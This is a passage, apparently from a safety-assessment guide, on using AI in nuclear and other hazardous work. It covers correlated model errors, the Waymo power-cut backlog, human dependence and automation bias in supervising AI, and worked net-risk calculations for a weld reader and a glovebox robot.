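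Language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An operator who checks one model's answer with a second could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation.

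People offering a second opinion are more independent than AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

As with the skin images, a person and an AI share some errors but not all. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared radiologists with an AI program on mammograms from 454 cases of cancer in the second breast. The radiologists missed 211 and the AI missed 183. Both missed 145 of the same cancers, compared with about 85 if their errors had been unrelated. The radiologists found the other 38 cancers that the AI missed.

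### What diversity protects against

An old software experiment helps to show when diversity is worth paying for. In 1986 Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent versions would. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents writing the programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 versions on a million random tests, and two or more versions failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

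Many of the faulty versions contained the same geometric mistake. They were supposed to calculate the smallest circle enclosing three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Versions written by different agents or in different programming languages still had faults in common. Adelard expects language models to write more and more of the code in off-the-shelf products, so safety devices from two manufacturers could contain the same mistake.

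Yet when Ron and colleagues combined the versions in threes and took a majority vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. One very bad version had caused more than half of the single-version failures, and voting corrected these when its two partners were right. The trios that still failed did so on about 416 tests each, because at least two members were wrong on the same test, which voting cannot correct.

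If a radiographer looks at every weld film that either of two models flags, the pair can't miss more defects than the better model would miss alone. Suppose a faulty update raises one model's miss rate to 50% while the other's stays at 5%. The 20 sites then miss at most 100 defects that year, instead of the 1,000 they would miss with the faulty model alone, even if the two models miss many of the same defects. This works only if the update doesn't reach both models, and each model adds its own false alarms to the radiographers' work.

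A cheaper option is to give ten sites one supplier's model and ten sites another's. If each supplier independently has a bad year once in 20 years, the average stays at 145 missed defects a year. The usual bad year falls to 550, but bad years happen about twice as often.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up.

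Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that it detected dark signals from about noon. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Press and city reports of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis evidently give the number of stops, not cars.

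SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's emergency line, and that the company has 70 remote staff for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

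This was a common-cause failure, although the AI models were not all making the same error. Each request for help was reasonable on its own, but the shared safeguard failed because the power cut made hundreds of cars need the same few people in the same hour. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. The cars also got in one another's way, and according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, an operator that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam. An assessor who multiplied one car's small chance of getting stuck by the number of cars would have missed the problem.

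On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, possibly because of a shared technical fault. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating its cause.

The weld sites could have a problem like San Francisco's if they shared one pool of radiographers. Suppose the AI normally refers a tenth of films to the pool, and the pool can handle that many. If a scanner update made the images look unfamiliar and the monitors at all 20 sites rejected every film, the pool would get ten times its usual work. The radiographers would either delay the sites or rush their checks.

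### What to report besides the average

For the 20 sites, an assessor should report both the 145 and the bad year's 1,000, and say how often such a year might come. That frequency is the hardest figure to support. The AI does better than the inspectors on average if fewer than one year in nine is bad, but showing that with 95% confidence would take 26 years without a bad one. The size of a bad year is easier to investigate, because engineers can feed the model wrongly scaled or badly exposed images and measure how far its miss rate rises. The upper limit is 2,000, which would happen if the model cleared everything.

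The assessor should also report how quickly someone would notice the failure. At a 50% miss rate, the 20 sites miss 75 extra defects a month, so about six weeks would cancel the AI's advantage over the inspectors for the whole year. If every site hides 20 known defects a month in its workload, as suggested earlier, and sends the results to one place, there will be about 13 test results a day. A healthy model would miss fewer than one of these a day and the faulty one six or seven, so the fault would be obvious within days. Pooling would also reveal a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10% in about a month, while a single site would need about a year. The test films have to go through the scanner like any others, because saved image files would not reveal a scanner fault.

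Errors discovered quickly can also be corrected. If the sites have kept their films, radiographers can re-read the roughly 17,000 from one month and find most of the missed defects before the welds fail.

Finally, the assessor should say whether the sites can stage the rollout, with one site trying each new version while the others keep the old one. The table shows how much noticing and staging reduce the number of defects missed each year across all 20 sites.

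| Arrangement | Normal year | Year with a faulty update | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, no AI | 200 | Not applicable | 200 |
| AI everywhere, fault lasts all year | 100 | 1,000 | 145 |
| AI everywhere, fault found after a month | 100 | 175 | 104 |
| Update tried at one site, fault found after a month | 100 | 104 | 100 |

Staging costs little, but it catches only faults that appear during the trial. It would miss a new alloy that arrives at every site in the same month, or a fault that an unusual film triggers two years later. A small trial can also miss problems that appear only at larger scale. Waymo set up its confirmation requests during its early deployment, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. After December it added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety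 regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should also make sure operators have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. The weld sites could test their backup by sending every film from all 20 sites to the radiographers one morning, without warning, and timing how long they take to clear the queue.

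## Relying on a person to catch the AI's failures

No simple device can tell whether the AI weld reader was right to clear a film, so the obvious safeguard is a radiographer who rereads the cleared films. The AI misses five defects a year and the radiographer misses one defect in ten, so an assessor who treated the radiographer as an independent check would multiply the two figures and estimate that together they miss half a defect a year.

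That is correct only if the AI's misses are no harder to see than other defects and the radiographer reads a film marked "cleared" as carefully as an unmarked one. If either assumption fails, the radiographer will overlook more than one in ten of the defects the AI missed.

### How much one error raises the chance of another

THERP, the method that divides a task into small steps, has a standard way to allow for this. The analyst starts with *k*, the chance that the second person fails when nothing connects the two. The analyst then assumes that the first error spoils a fraction *d* of the cases that the second person would otherwise have got right:

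chance that the second person also fails = *k* + *d* × (1 − *k*)

The THERP handbook gives five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas are the one above with different values of *d*. For the weld site, *k* is 0.1. The last column assumes that the site treats a weld as defective if either the AI or the radiographer flags it.

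| Dependence | *d* | THERP's formula | Chance that the radiographer misses what the AI missed | Defects the pair misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 10% | 0.5 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 0.7 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 22.9% | 1.1 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 55% | 2.75 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 5 |

The choice of level changes the answer tenfold, but the levels have a weak basis. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gives no technical reason for the fractions 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 and recommends revising them once data become available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

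Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure *d* from records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, *d* ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each figure is based on 12 to 16 runs, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. Every pair they list had at least one such run, so a value of zero could not appear. Still, the results suggest that THERP's low and moderate levels may be too optimistic. The formulas also describe one human action following another, so using them when the first action is an AI's extends the method.

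*LAION-C* reports how much human and AI errors overlap on pictures of everyday objects. If the weld reader's errors overlapped with the inspectors' to the same degree, the inspectors would miss between 1.6 and 3.7 of the five defects the AI missed, which puts *d* between 24% and 71%. The same calculation for the mammograms of cancer in the second breast gives a *d* of 61%. In both comparisons the people worked without seeing the AI's answers, so the overlap came only from images that were hard for both people and AI.

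Seeing the AI's answer can add to the overlap. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) traces dependence between human errors to a mistaken picture of the situation that carries over from one action to the next. A wrong diagnosis makes a second error more likely, but a slip, such as pressing the wrong button, doesn't if the operator still understands what is going on. A different crew or more time may not help, because a whole organisation can share the same wrong picture. New information breaks the link if it is strong enough to change people's minds. A radiographer who receives only the film and the word "cleared" has no such information, whereas an ultrasonic test of the same weld would provide some.

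Procedures that require an independent check often don't produce one. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) describes a study of hospital nurses who had to double-check medicines. They followed the rule more than 90% of the time, but the second check was independent in only 1% of cases. The researchers found no significant link between the mandatory checks and the number of medication errors.

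### Who has the last word

The table assumes that nobody can overrule an alarm, but in practice somebody usually can. Adelard suggests using AI as a second check that alerts an operator when the two disagree, and expects that the operator would still have to make the final decision because the AI's reliability is hard to demonstrate.

Suppose the radiographer reads every film, sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. The AI correctly flags 95 of the 100 defects. If the radiographer wrongly dismisses 10% of those alarms, 9.5 defects get through. At high dependence, the radiographer also misses 2.75 of the five defects that the AI missed. The pair then misses about 12 defects a year, more than the radiographer alone (10) or the AI alone (5). Even at zero dependence, the pair misses 10 (9.5 + 0.5), the same as the radiographer alone, because the radiographer misses 10% of defects whether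 or not the AI flags them.

The figure of 12 assumes that trust in the AI makes the radiographer do badly on the five films it cleared. If those films were simply harder, more of the radiographer's ten misses would be among those five and fewer among the other 95, and the total would stay at ten.

An alarm should also make the radiographer look more carefully, so they may well dismiss fewer than 10% of real alarms. At high dependence, the pair does better than the radiographer alone if the radiographer wrongly dismisses at most seven real alarms a year, and better than the AI alone if they wrongly dismiss at most two.

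People don't always make good use of an AI that outperforms them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access either rejected many of its good answers or never got them from it.

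### One real alarm in eleven

The site could forbid the radiographer from overruling the AI, but it would then have to repair or retest every weld the AI flags. Defects are rare, so most of those welds could be sound. If the AI raises a false alarm on 10% of the 9,900 sound welds, it produces 990 false alarms a year alongside 95 real ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real.

Checking the 1,085 alarms takes only 54 hours a year at three minutes a film. But the radiographer learns to expect false alarms, and could dismiss every alarm without looking and be right 91% of the time. If the false alarm rate fell to 1%, there would be 99 false alarms and about half of all alarms would be real.

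A compromise is to send every alarm that the radiographer dismisses to a second radiographer who doesn't know about the first decision. That would add about 1,000 readings a year, which would take 50 hours. If the second radiographer's errors were independent of the first's, both would dismiss only about one real alarm a year, and the total at high dependence would fall from 12 to 3.7. If the two radiographers were themselves highly dependent, the total would fall only to 8.

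Re-reading the 8,915 cleared films is far more tedious, because only five show a defect. A radiographer spending three minutes on each film would come across a defect on average once every 89 hours, or about 11 full working days, which is a long time to stay alert.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alarm, without checking enough. A radiographer who passes a cracked weld because the AI raised no alarm makes an error of omission. One who rejects a sound weld only because the AI flagged it makes an error of commission.

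Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, collects the main experiments, most of them medical. In a randomised study across 13 American states, clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases with help from an AI. An accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also gave explanations, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

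On those figures, the AI helps overall unless the biased version handles more than about 20% to 28% of cases, so even poor supervision can be worth having on average. But a safety assessor mainly wants the supervisor to catch the AI's errors, and when the AI was wrong, the clinicians did worse than they would have done alone.

An older experiment gives a rough estimate of *d*. Medical residents read electrocardiograms with and without a computer's interpretations. When the researchers deliberately made those interpretations wrong, the residents' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%, a loss of 16% of their correct readings. That is close to THERP's moderate level, but it measures only the effect of bad advice. A radiographer reading welds would also miss some of the same defects as the AI because some films are hard for both. With the two effects combined, the radiographer would miss between about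 two and four of the five defects the AI misses. These numbers come from other tasks, but they make high dependence a more defensible starting point than moderate.

The 16% can also be used to estimate how much a supervisor helps when the AI fails badly. Suppose a faulty update makes the AI miss 50 of the site's 100 defects. Many of these would be obvious to a person, so hard films would explain little of the overlap between the AI's misses and the radiographer's. With *d* at 16%, a radiographer who re-read every cleared film would miss about 12 of the 50. Without that check, all 50 would go undetected. Inspectors working without the AI would have missed 10 of the 100.

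Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it, according to the systematic reviews that Stein cites. Warnings help little. In a simulator, some pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not. Sánchez reports that doctors with training in AI were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Training works better when operators experience deliberate failures of the automation than when an instructor only tells them that failures are possible. People who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both kinds, but a duty to follow a procedure gave no similar protection.

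### Watching and taking over

The supervisor of the glovebox robot has a different job, watching an arm that usually works correctly and stepping in when it doesn't. According to the NRC's guidance on SPAR-H, people are bad at this, and their performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. A site could rotate two supervisors every half hour, though the second would reduce the savings that justified the robot.

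An operator has to do more than notice a problem. In Adelard's account, the operator first suspects that something is wrong, then establishes that there is an error, finds its cause, stops it from doing more harm and corrects it. Some of these steps may involve telling someone else. If the glovebox supervisor must notice an odd movement, recognise it as a fault and press the right button, and has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, the chance of succeeding at all three is 73%.

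The supervisor also has to be fast enough. If the arm is 20 centimetres from the wall and moving at 25 centimetres a second, it hits in 0.8 seconds. Nobody watching a screen in another room can reliably see, understand and stop that movement in time, so the assessor should give the supervisor no credit for preventing the collision and rely on the force switch instead. The supervisor can still deserve credit for slower problems, such as an arm that keeps putting containers in the wrong rack.

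In the 2023 sandbox's other arrangement, a person steers the arm and the AI pushes back against dangerous movements. This largely avoids the handover because the person is already in control.

Taking over from automation is hardest when it stops working in an unusual situation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not carry out the manual recovery that the situation required, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic. Stein warns against reducing this accident to automation bias, but uses it to show that skills shaped by automation can be fragile once the automation stops.

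CNSC, ONR and NRC list points to settle in advance: how anyone will know that a person needs to step in, how control will pass to that person, and when the AI can resume control. They also warn that if the system usually works well, the person may stop monitoring it and is then "no longer an effective backup to the AI system", a problem that no handover procedure solves.

### Does the supervisor keep the skill?

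A supervisor has to be able to do the task to judge whether the AI did it properly. Adelard requires this ability for competence, and warns that relying too much on the AI could cause supervisors to lose it.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study in Poland of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies. AI systems for colonoscopy mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor moves the camera. According to Sánchez, the researchers compared examinations done without AI before the clinics began using it routinely with examinations done without AI afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

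The doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth, possibly because they had lost skill. Weld inspectors whose detection rate fell by the same share would miss 29 defects in 100 instead of ten whenever the AI was out of service. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or the workload, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal to investigate.

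A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
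|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while the AI was on. The trial was large enough to make a fall like the Polish one unlikely for growths of this size. It would not have shown a loss confined to smaller growths, though, and in an earlier trial AI helped most with small adenomas. The Norwegian doctors also aimed for only about 100 examinations each with the AI, which may be too few to change their habits.

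*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but it studied only six. The studies don't establish that AI use erodes skill, and none follows people for the ten or twenty years of a working life at a nuclear site. A site can settle the question for its own staff by having inspectors read some films without the AI every month and tracking their miss rate.

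### Where the pair works well

The strongest evidence that people and AI can do better together comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per woman to roughly 1.1.

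To check whether the extra detections came with more missed cancers, the researchers counted the cancers found between screening rounds, which include those the readers had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the result is good evidence that AI had not made screening worse. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

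This success is easier in screening because the task is narrow, the radiologists already know how to do it alone, and nobody has to respond within seconds. The alarms are also believable. In an interim analysis, radiologists recalled about 22 women per 1,000 in the AI group and found cancer in about six, so more than a quarter of those recalled had cancer, even though the disease is rarer than defects at the weld site.

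The trial showed that a radiologist and AI together do better than two radiologists, but it had no group in which the AI read alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. Its results also may not hold in routine use. In a randomised colonoscopy trial, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026), which covered 17,604 examinations, reported a rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without, and no significant difference for advanced adenomas.

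### When the safety reviewers use AI themselves

Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, focuses on the people who review safety evidence. An AI might summarise a thousand-page submission for them, check it against the regulations or point out anomalies. Most research on automation bias concerns decisions that take seconds or minutes, but a nuclear review can last months or years.

The slower pace helps in some ways. Reviewers are under less pressure, there are several layers of review, and each reviewer has to write down reasons that others can challenge. But Stein argues that the slower pace also gives bad habits time to form. Users of a tool that is right 95% of the time learn that checking is usually unnecessary, and the tool's worst errors may come after they have learned this. Staff who no longer do routine checks by hand may lose the ability to spot the tool's mistakes, and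 each reviewer may assume that someone else has looked. In one experiment, teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag.

Layers of review catch fewer failures than they appear to if everyone reads the same AI summary. Suppose each of three reviewers would overlook a particular flaw one time in ten. If they work independently, all three overlook it once in 1,000 cases. If the second and third are each highly dependent on the one before, with a 55% chance of overlooking the flaw when the previous reviewer did, all three overlook it in about 3% of cases (0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55), which is 30 times as often.

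Stein cites the American Patriot air defence system as a past example of oversight that existed mostly on paper. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its operators trusted its automated classifications and fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A later analysis blamed training and organisational culture more than the individual crews.

Stein wants a qualified person to judge safety-significant findings before seeing the AI's answer. Every AI finding should link to the document or rule behind it, a named person should answer for each judgement, and staff should do some reviews without AI. Managers should also track how often reviewers accept the AI's findings and how many planted errors they catch.

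Stein concedes that there is little direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review, because few regulators use it on a large scale yet. The argument extends findings from doctors and pilots to much slower work, and nobody has measured the gradual decline it predicts. The proposed monitoring would measure it, but managers would have to interpret the results carefully. A rising acceptance rate could mean that reviewers have stopped checking or that the AI has improved, and managers can tell which only by seeing whether reviewers catch the planted errors. Reading the evidence before the AI's answer is worth adopting even if the prediction is too pessimistic, because it addresses the cause of reviewers' dependence on the AI.

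### Questions to ask before crediting a supervisor

1. **Which cases does the supervisor see?** A radiographer who re-reads only a sample of the cleared films gives no protection on the rest.
2. **How long does the supervisor have in the worst plausible case?** The site should time people in unannounced drills, because estimates made at a desk leave out the moment of confusion.
3. **What does the supervisor know that the AI doesn't?** A second source of information, or a first reading without the AI's answer, is a reason to assume lower dependence. A signature on the same screen is not.
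4. **Who wins a disagreement, and what does disagreeing cost?** If overruling the AI means an hour of paperwork or a complaint about the schedule, few people will do it.
5. **How many alarms are real?** The assessor should work this out from the expected number of defects at the site, since the AI's accuracy on a balanced test set says little about it.
6. **When did the supervisor last do the task without the AI, and how well?**
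7. **How many systems will one person supervise in the busiest hour?** A power cut or a faulty update can make them all need help at once.
8. **How many planted errors do supervisors catch?** The site can mark films with known defects as "cleared" and slip them into the normal work. Fifteen such films are too few, because a supervisor who catches seven of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 21% to 73%. About 100 would narrow the range to roughly ten points either way. Until the site has such a result, the assessor should assume at least high dependence.

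## Weighing the risk removed against the risk added

By now the assessor has estimates of how often people fail, how often the AI fails, which failures happen together and how many of them a supervisor would catch. The assessor combines these to calculate the net risk, which is the risk to everyone affected after the change minus the risk before it. If the net risk is negative, the change makes people safer overall.

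If the pressure test catches the AI weld reader's misses as readily as the inspectors', the AI lets an average of 0.5 bad welds a year into service, compared with 1 for the inspectors, a net reduction of 0.5 a year. Most comparisons are harder, because the harm the AI prevents differs in kind from the harm it causes, or falls on different people.

### Three ways to justify an AI that can fail

Any AI component will sometimes give a wrong output, and the safety case has to explain why the site can accept that. Adelard identifies three claims an operator can make.

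The operator can claim that a failure does no harm. This might be true of an AI that looks for trends in old maintenance records and has no connection to any equipment. But staff may act on those trends, so the operator also has to show that bad advice can't lead anyone to weaken a safeguard.

Alternatively, the operator can claim that something else would prevent the harm a failure could do. The force switch could do this in the glovebox. A supervisor can also do it, if drills show that they react in time.

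The remaining claim is that the AI prevents greater risks than it creates. An operator making this claim accepts that some harm may occur and has to weigh it against the harm avoided.

Most safety cases need more than one of these claims. For the weld reader, the pressure test catches 4.5 of the five misses. The operator has to justify the other 0.5 by pointing out that the inspectors would have let through one. The more defects the test catches, the less the safety case depends on estimates of what the reader and the inspectors each miss.

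### What AI can add, and what reduces the gain

Adelard sorts the possible benefits into new functions, better performance and automation, and each has its own weaknesses.

Some functions, such as predicting failures from huge sets of plant data or running a large fleet of vehicles, are impossible without AI or would take more people than any operator could hire. Adelard expects the greatest benefits from these functions, but also the greatest difficulty in showing that the AI works. If nobody else can do the task, it is hard to check the AI's work, and nobody can take over when it fails. Limiting the AI's outputs to known safe values also limits the benefit. Replacing a lorry that carries ten containers with ten small vehicles that carry one each puts less material at risk in a single crash, but a software fault common to all ten vehicles could crash them all.

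AI can also do an existing job better, for example by planning a robot's movements to put less stress on the equipment. Adelard thinks an AI is unlikely to beat the existing method on every input, and doubts that a small advantage on some inputs could justify significant new hazards. The case for AI is weaker still if conventional equipment already does the job reliably, although that equipment can then serve as a back-up. Detecting faults faster may not reduce the overall risk either. If an AI monitor spots two faults a year early enough to avoid a reactor shutdown but causes three unnecessary shutdowns a year, the protection systems have to act one more time each year than before.

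Automation reduces risk by taking a person away from a hazard, even if the AI does the job no better, but it adds risk when people have to deal with a failed machine. According to Adelard, if a failure or the recovery from it is far more dangerous than the original task, justifying the confidence the operator would need in the AI is probably infeasible. At the other extreme, if failures have negligible consequences and recovery is no more dangerous than the task, the risk may be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

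### The glovebox in numbers

The glovebox lies between those extremes. For a similar case, CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that the risk of the AI damaging the containment "may be negligible compared to the benefit of reduced dose to operators". They also advise designers to consider how people would recover from failures.

To check whether the risk is negligible, suppose each of the ten workers receives 5 millisieverts (mSv) a year. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that reflects possible harm to the body. Their combined dose is 50 person-mSv a year, all of which the robot would prevent. Adding doses this way assumes that harm is proportional to dose, the usual working assumption in radiation protection.

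The robot jams 12 times a year. Each time, two people have to free it and each receives 1 mSv, so jams cost 24 person-mSv a year. A breach of the box costs 200 person-mSv, shared between the staff nearby and the people who clean up. If the robot causes *b* more breaches a year than the workers did, then

yearly gain = 50 − 24 − 200 × *b*

The gain falls to zero when *b* is 26 ÷ 200, or 0.13, about one extra breach every eight years. An assessor who forgot the jams would get 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25, and might approve a robot that increases the total dose. With 25 jams a year, the robot would not reduce the total dose even if it never breached the box.

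The site can't confirm by trial that the robot stays below 0.13 breaches a year, because one robot would have to run for 23 years without a breach to show this with 95% confidence. The assessor has to calculate the rate from its components instead. In the earlier calculation, the force switch failed to stop 0.01 unsafe movements a year. If each of those breached the box, breaches would add 2 person-mSv a year and the net gain would be 24. When the switch and the AI relied on the same force sensor, the switch failed to stop 0.11 a year. Breaches would then add 22 person-mSv, and the net gain would shrink to 4. Giving the switch its own sensor would therefore avoid 20 person-mSv a year, more than the 12 avoided by halving the number of jams.

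The total also doesn't show who receives the dose. HSE (2025) advises that when a safety measure transfers risk to other people, their added risk should count against the benefit. For example, a site might store less of a hazardous substance and have road tankers deliver it "just in time", which moves some of the risk to people along the route. The site has to count that risk only to the extent that it controls it. In the glovebox example, the jams transfer dose from the operators to whoever does the repairs. If the same two people clear all 12 jams, each receives 12 mSv a year, more than twice what any glovebox worker received before. If the ten former operators take turns, each receives 2.4 mSv. The total is 24 person-mSv either way, so the assessor should also report the highest individual dose, which is subject to legal limits whatever the total.

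### Alternatives and the robot's whole life

So far the robot has been compared only with the ten workers. ONR and the Environment Agency report that participants in the 2023 sandbox wanted operators to state the benefits of AI at the start and compare them with those of more traditional techniques. Safety engineers call comparing options like this "optioneering", and ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, has an appendix on it.

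Suppose the remotely steered arm without AI, mentioned earlier, also keeps all ten workers away from the box but jams only four times a year because its design is simpler. It would then save 50 − 8 = 42 person-mSv a year before counting breaches, 16 more than the AI robot. To make up the difference, the AI robot would have to prevent 0.08 breaches a year that a person steering the arm would cause, or about one every 12 years. The sandbox's other arrangement, in which a person steers and the AI pushes back against dangerous movements, is designed to prevent such breaches and may be a better use of AI here than a robot that works alone.

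ONR wants the comparison to cover risks over the system's lifetime as well as at one point in its operation. Participants in the 2023 workshops asked how the site would decontaminate and dismantle the robot, and whether a suitable disposal route existed. Suppose installing the robot exposes workers to a collective dose of 30 person-mSv and dismantling it exposes them to another 50. Averaged over a ten-year life, this adds 8 person-mSv a year. If the site scrapped the robot after three years, the total of 80 person-mSv would exceed the 78 that the robot had prevented.

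| What the assessor counts | Gain before breaches (person-mSv a year) | Extra breaches a year that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the workers' saved dose | 50 | 0.25 |
| Also the dose from clearing jams | 26 | 0.13 |
| Also installing and dismantling, over ten years | 18 | 0.09 |
| The same, compared with a remote arm without AI | −16 | None; the robot has to prevent 0.08 |

The last row assumes that the remote arm costs as much dose to install and dismantle as the robot.

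Assessing risk over a facility's whole life can also favour AI. ONR allows operators to consider the risks at related plants, and it hopes AI will help clear old nuclear facilities faster. Suppose an ageing waste store has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, and an AI that sorts waste would let the site empty it ten years sooner. That would avoid a leak risk of about 1%. An assessor who compared only the sorting errors of people and AI would miss this reduction.

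### Risk that turns up somewhere else

The regulators' example of an AI that reduces turbine maintenance shows how an assessor can miss an added risk. The site saves money and exposes fewer maintenance workers to accidents, and these benefits are easy to see.

Now suppose that the turbine trips once a year instead of once every two years, that each trip requires the reactor to shut down, and that the protection systems fail on one demand in 10,000. The expected frequency of a failed shutdown rises from once in 20,000 years to once in 10,000 years. An assessment of the AI alone or the protection systems alone would not show this change, because the AI has no connection to the protection systems and they are as reliable as before.

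An assessor can find such effects by following the AI's output to the next system and asking how often that system will now have to act. The AI might also reduce the risk by picking out the maintenance jobs that cause trips. A site can find out by counting trips before and after the change, although at one trip a year this would take many years.

Operators can also use up a safety gain by running the plant harder. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) organises an international sandbox called RegLab, whose first cycle examined an AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants saw possible benefits in earlier detection, better safety margins and lower costs. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants also considered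 using the AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits.

Suppose a plant develops four faults a year, each with a 1% chance of pushing it past a limit, so it passes the limit an average of 0.04 times a year. An AI that catches two of the four faults early halves this rate to 0.02. If the operator then runs the plant so close to the limit that each remaining fault has a 2% chance of pushing it over, the rate returns to 0.04. The plant earns more but is no safer. Whenever the AI is out of service, or has failed without anyone noticing, the rate is 0.08 a year, twice what it was before the site bought the AI.

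For this kind of use, the RegLab participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. One option is to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. They also concluded that an AI's explanation of its output is not enough to justify a use with high safety consequences. This fits the example, since an explanation doesn't restore the lost margin.

### When there is no reliable number for the AI

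The participants in the 2023 sandbox, like the three regulators a year later, saw no way to put a reliability figure on an AI component, and they feared that trying would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they advised operators to assume that the AI will fail, setting its probability of failure to 1, until engineers have ways to assess its uncertainty.

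This is a strict rule for the glovebox. Suppose the arm makes 2,000 movements a year that would break the box if they went wrong. If all of them go wrong and the switch fails once in 1,000 demands, two will break the box each year and cause a dose of 400 person-mSv, eight times the dose the robot saves. A switch alone is therefore not enough, which supports the participants' call for an enclosure that can withstand any force from the arm.

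The rule suits only the harm side of the comparison. If the robot failed at every task, the ten workers would return to the gloves and their dose would not fall. The assessor therefore needs a separate figure for the benefit, such as the measured share of containers the robot handles without help.

Data for that second figure may be scarce. ONR's 2026 report notes that there is little real-world evidence for comparing AI with the alternatives, because AI is relatively new. Weld data are scarce partly because careful manufacturing produces few defects for the AI to learn from. RegLab participants considered data quality as important as quantity, and suggested that independent people verify the quality.

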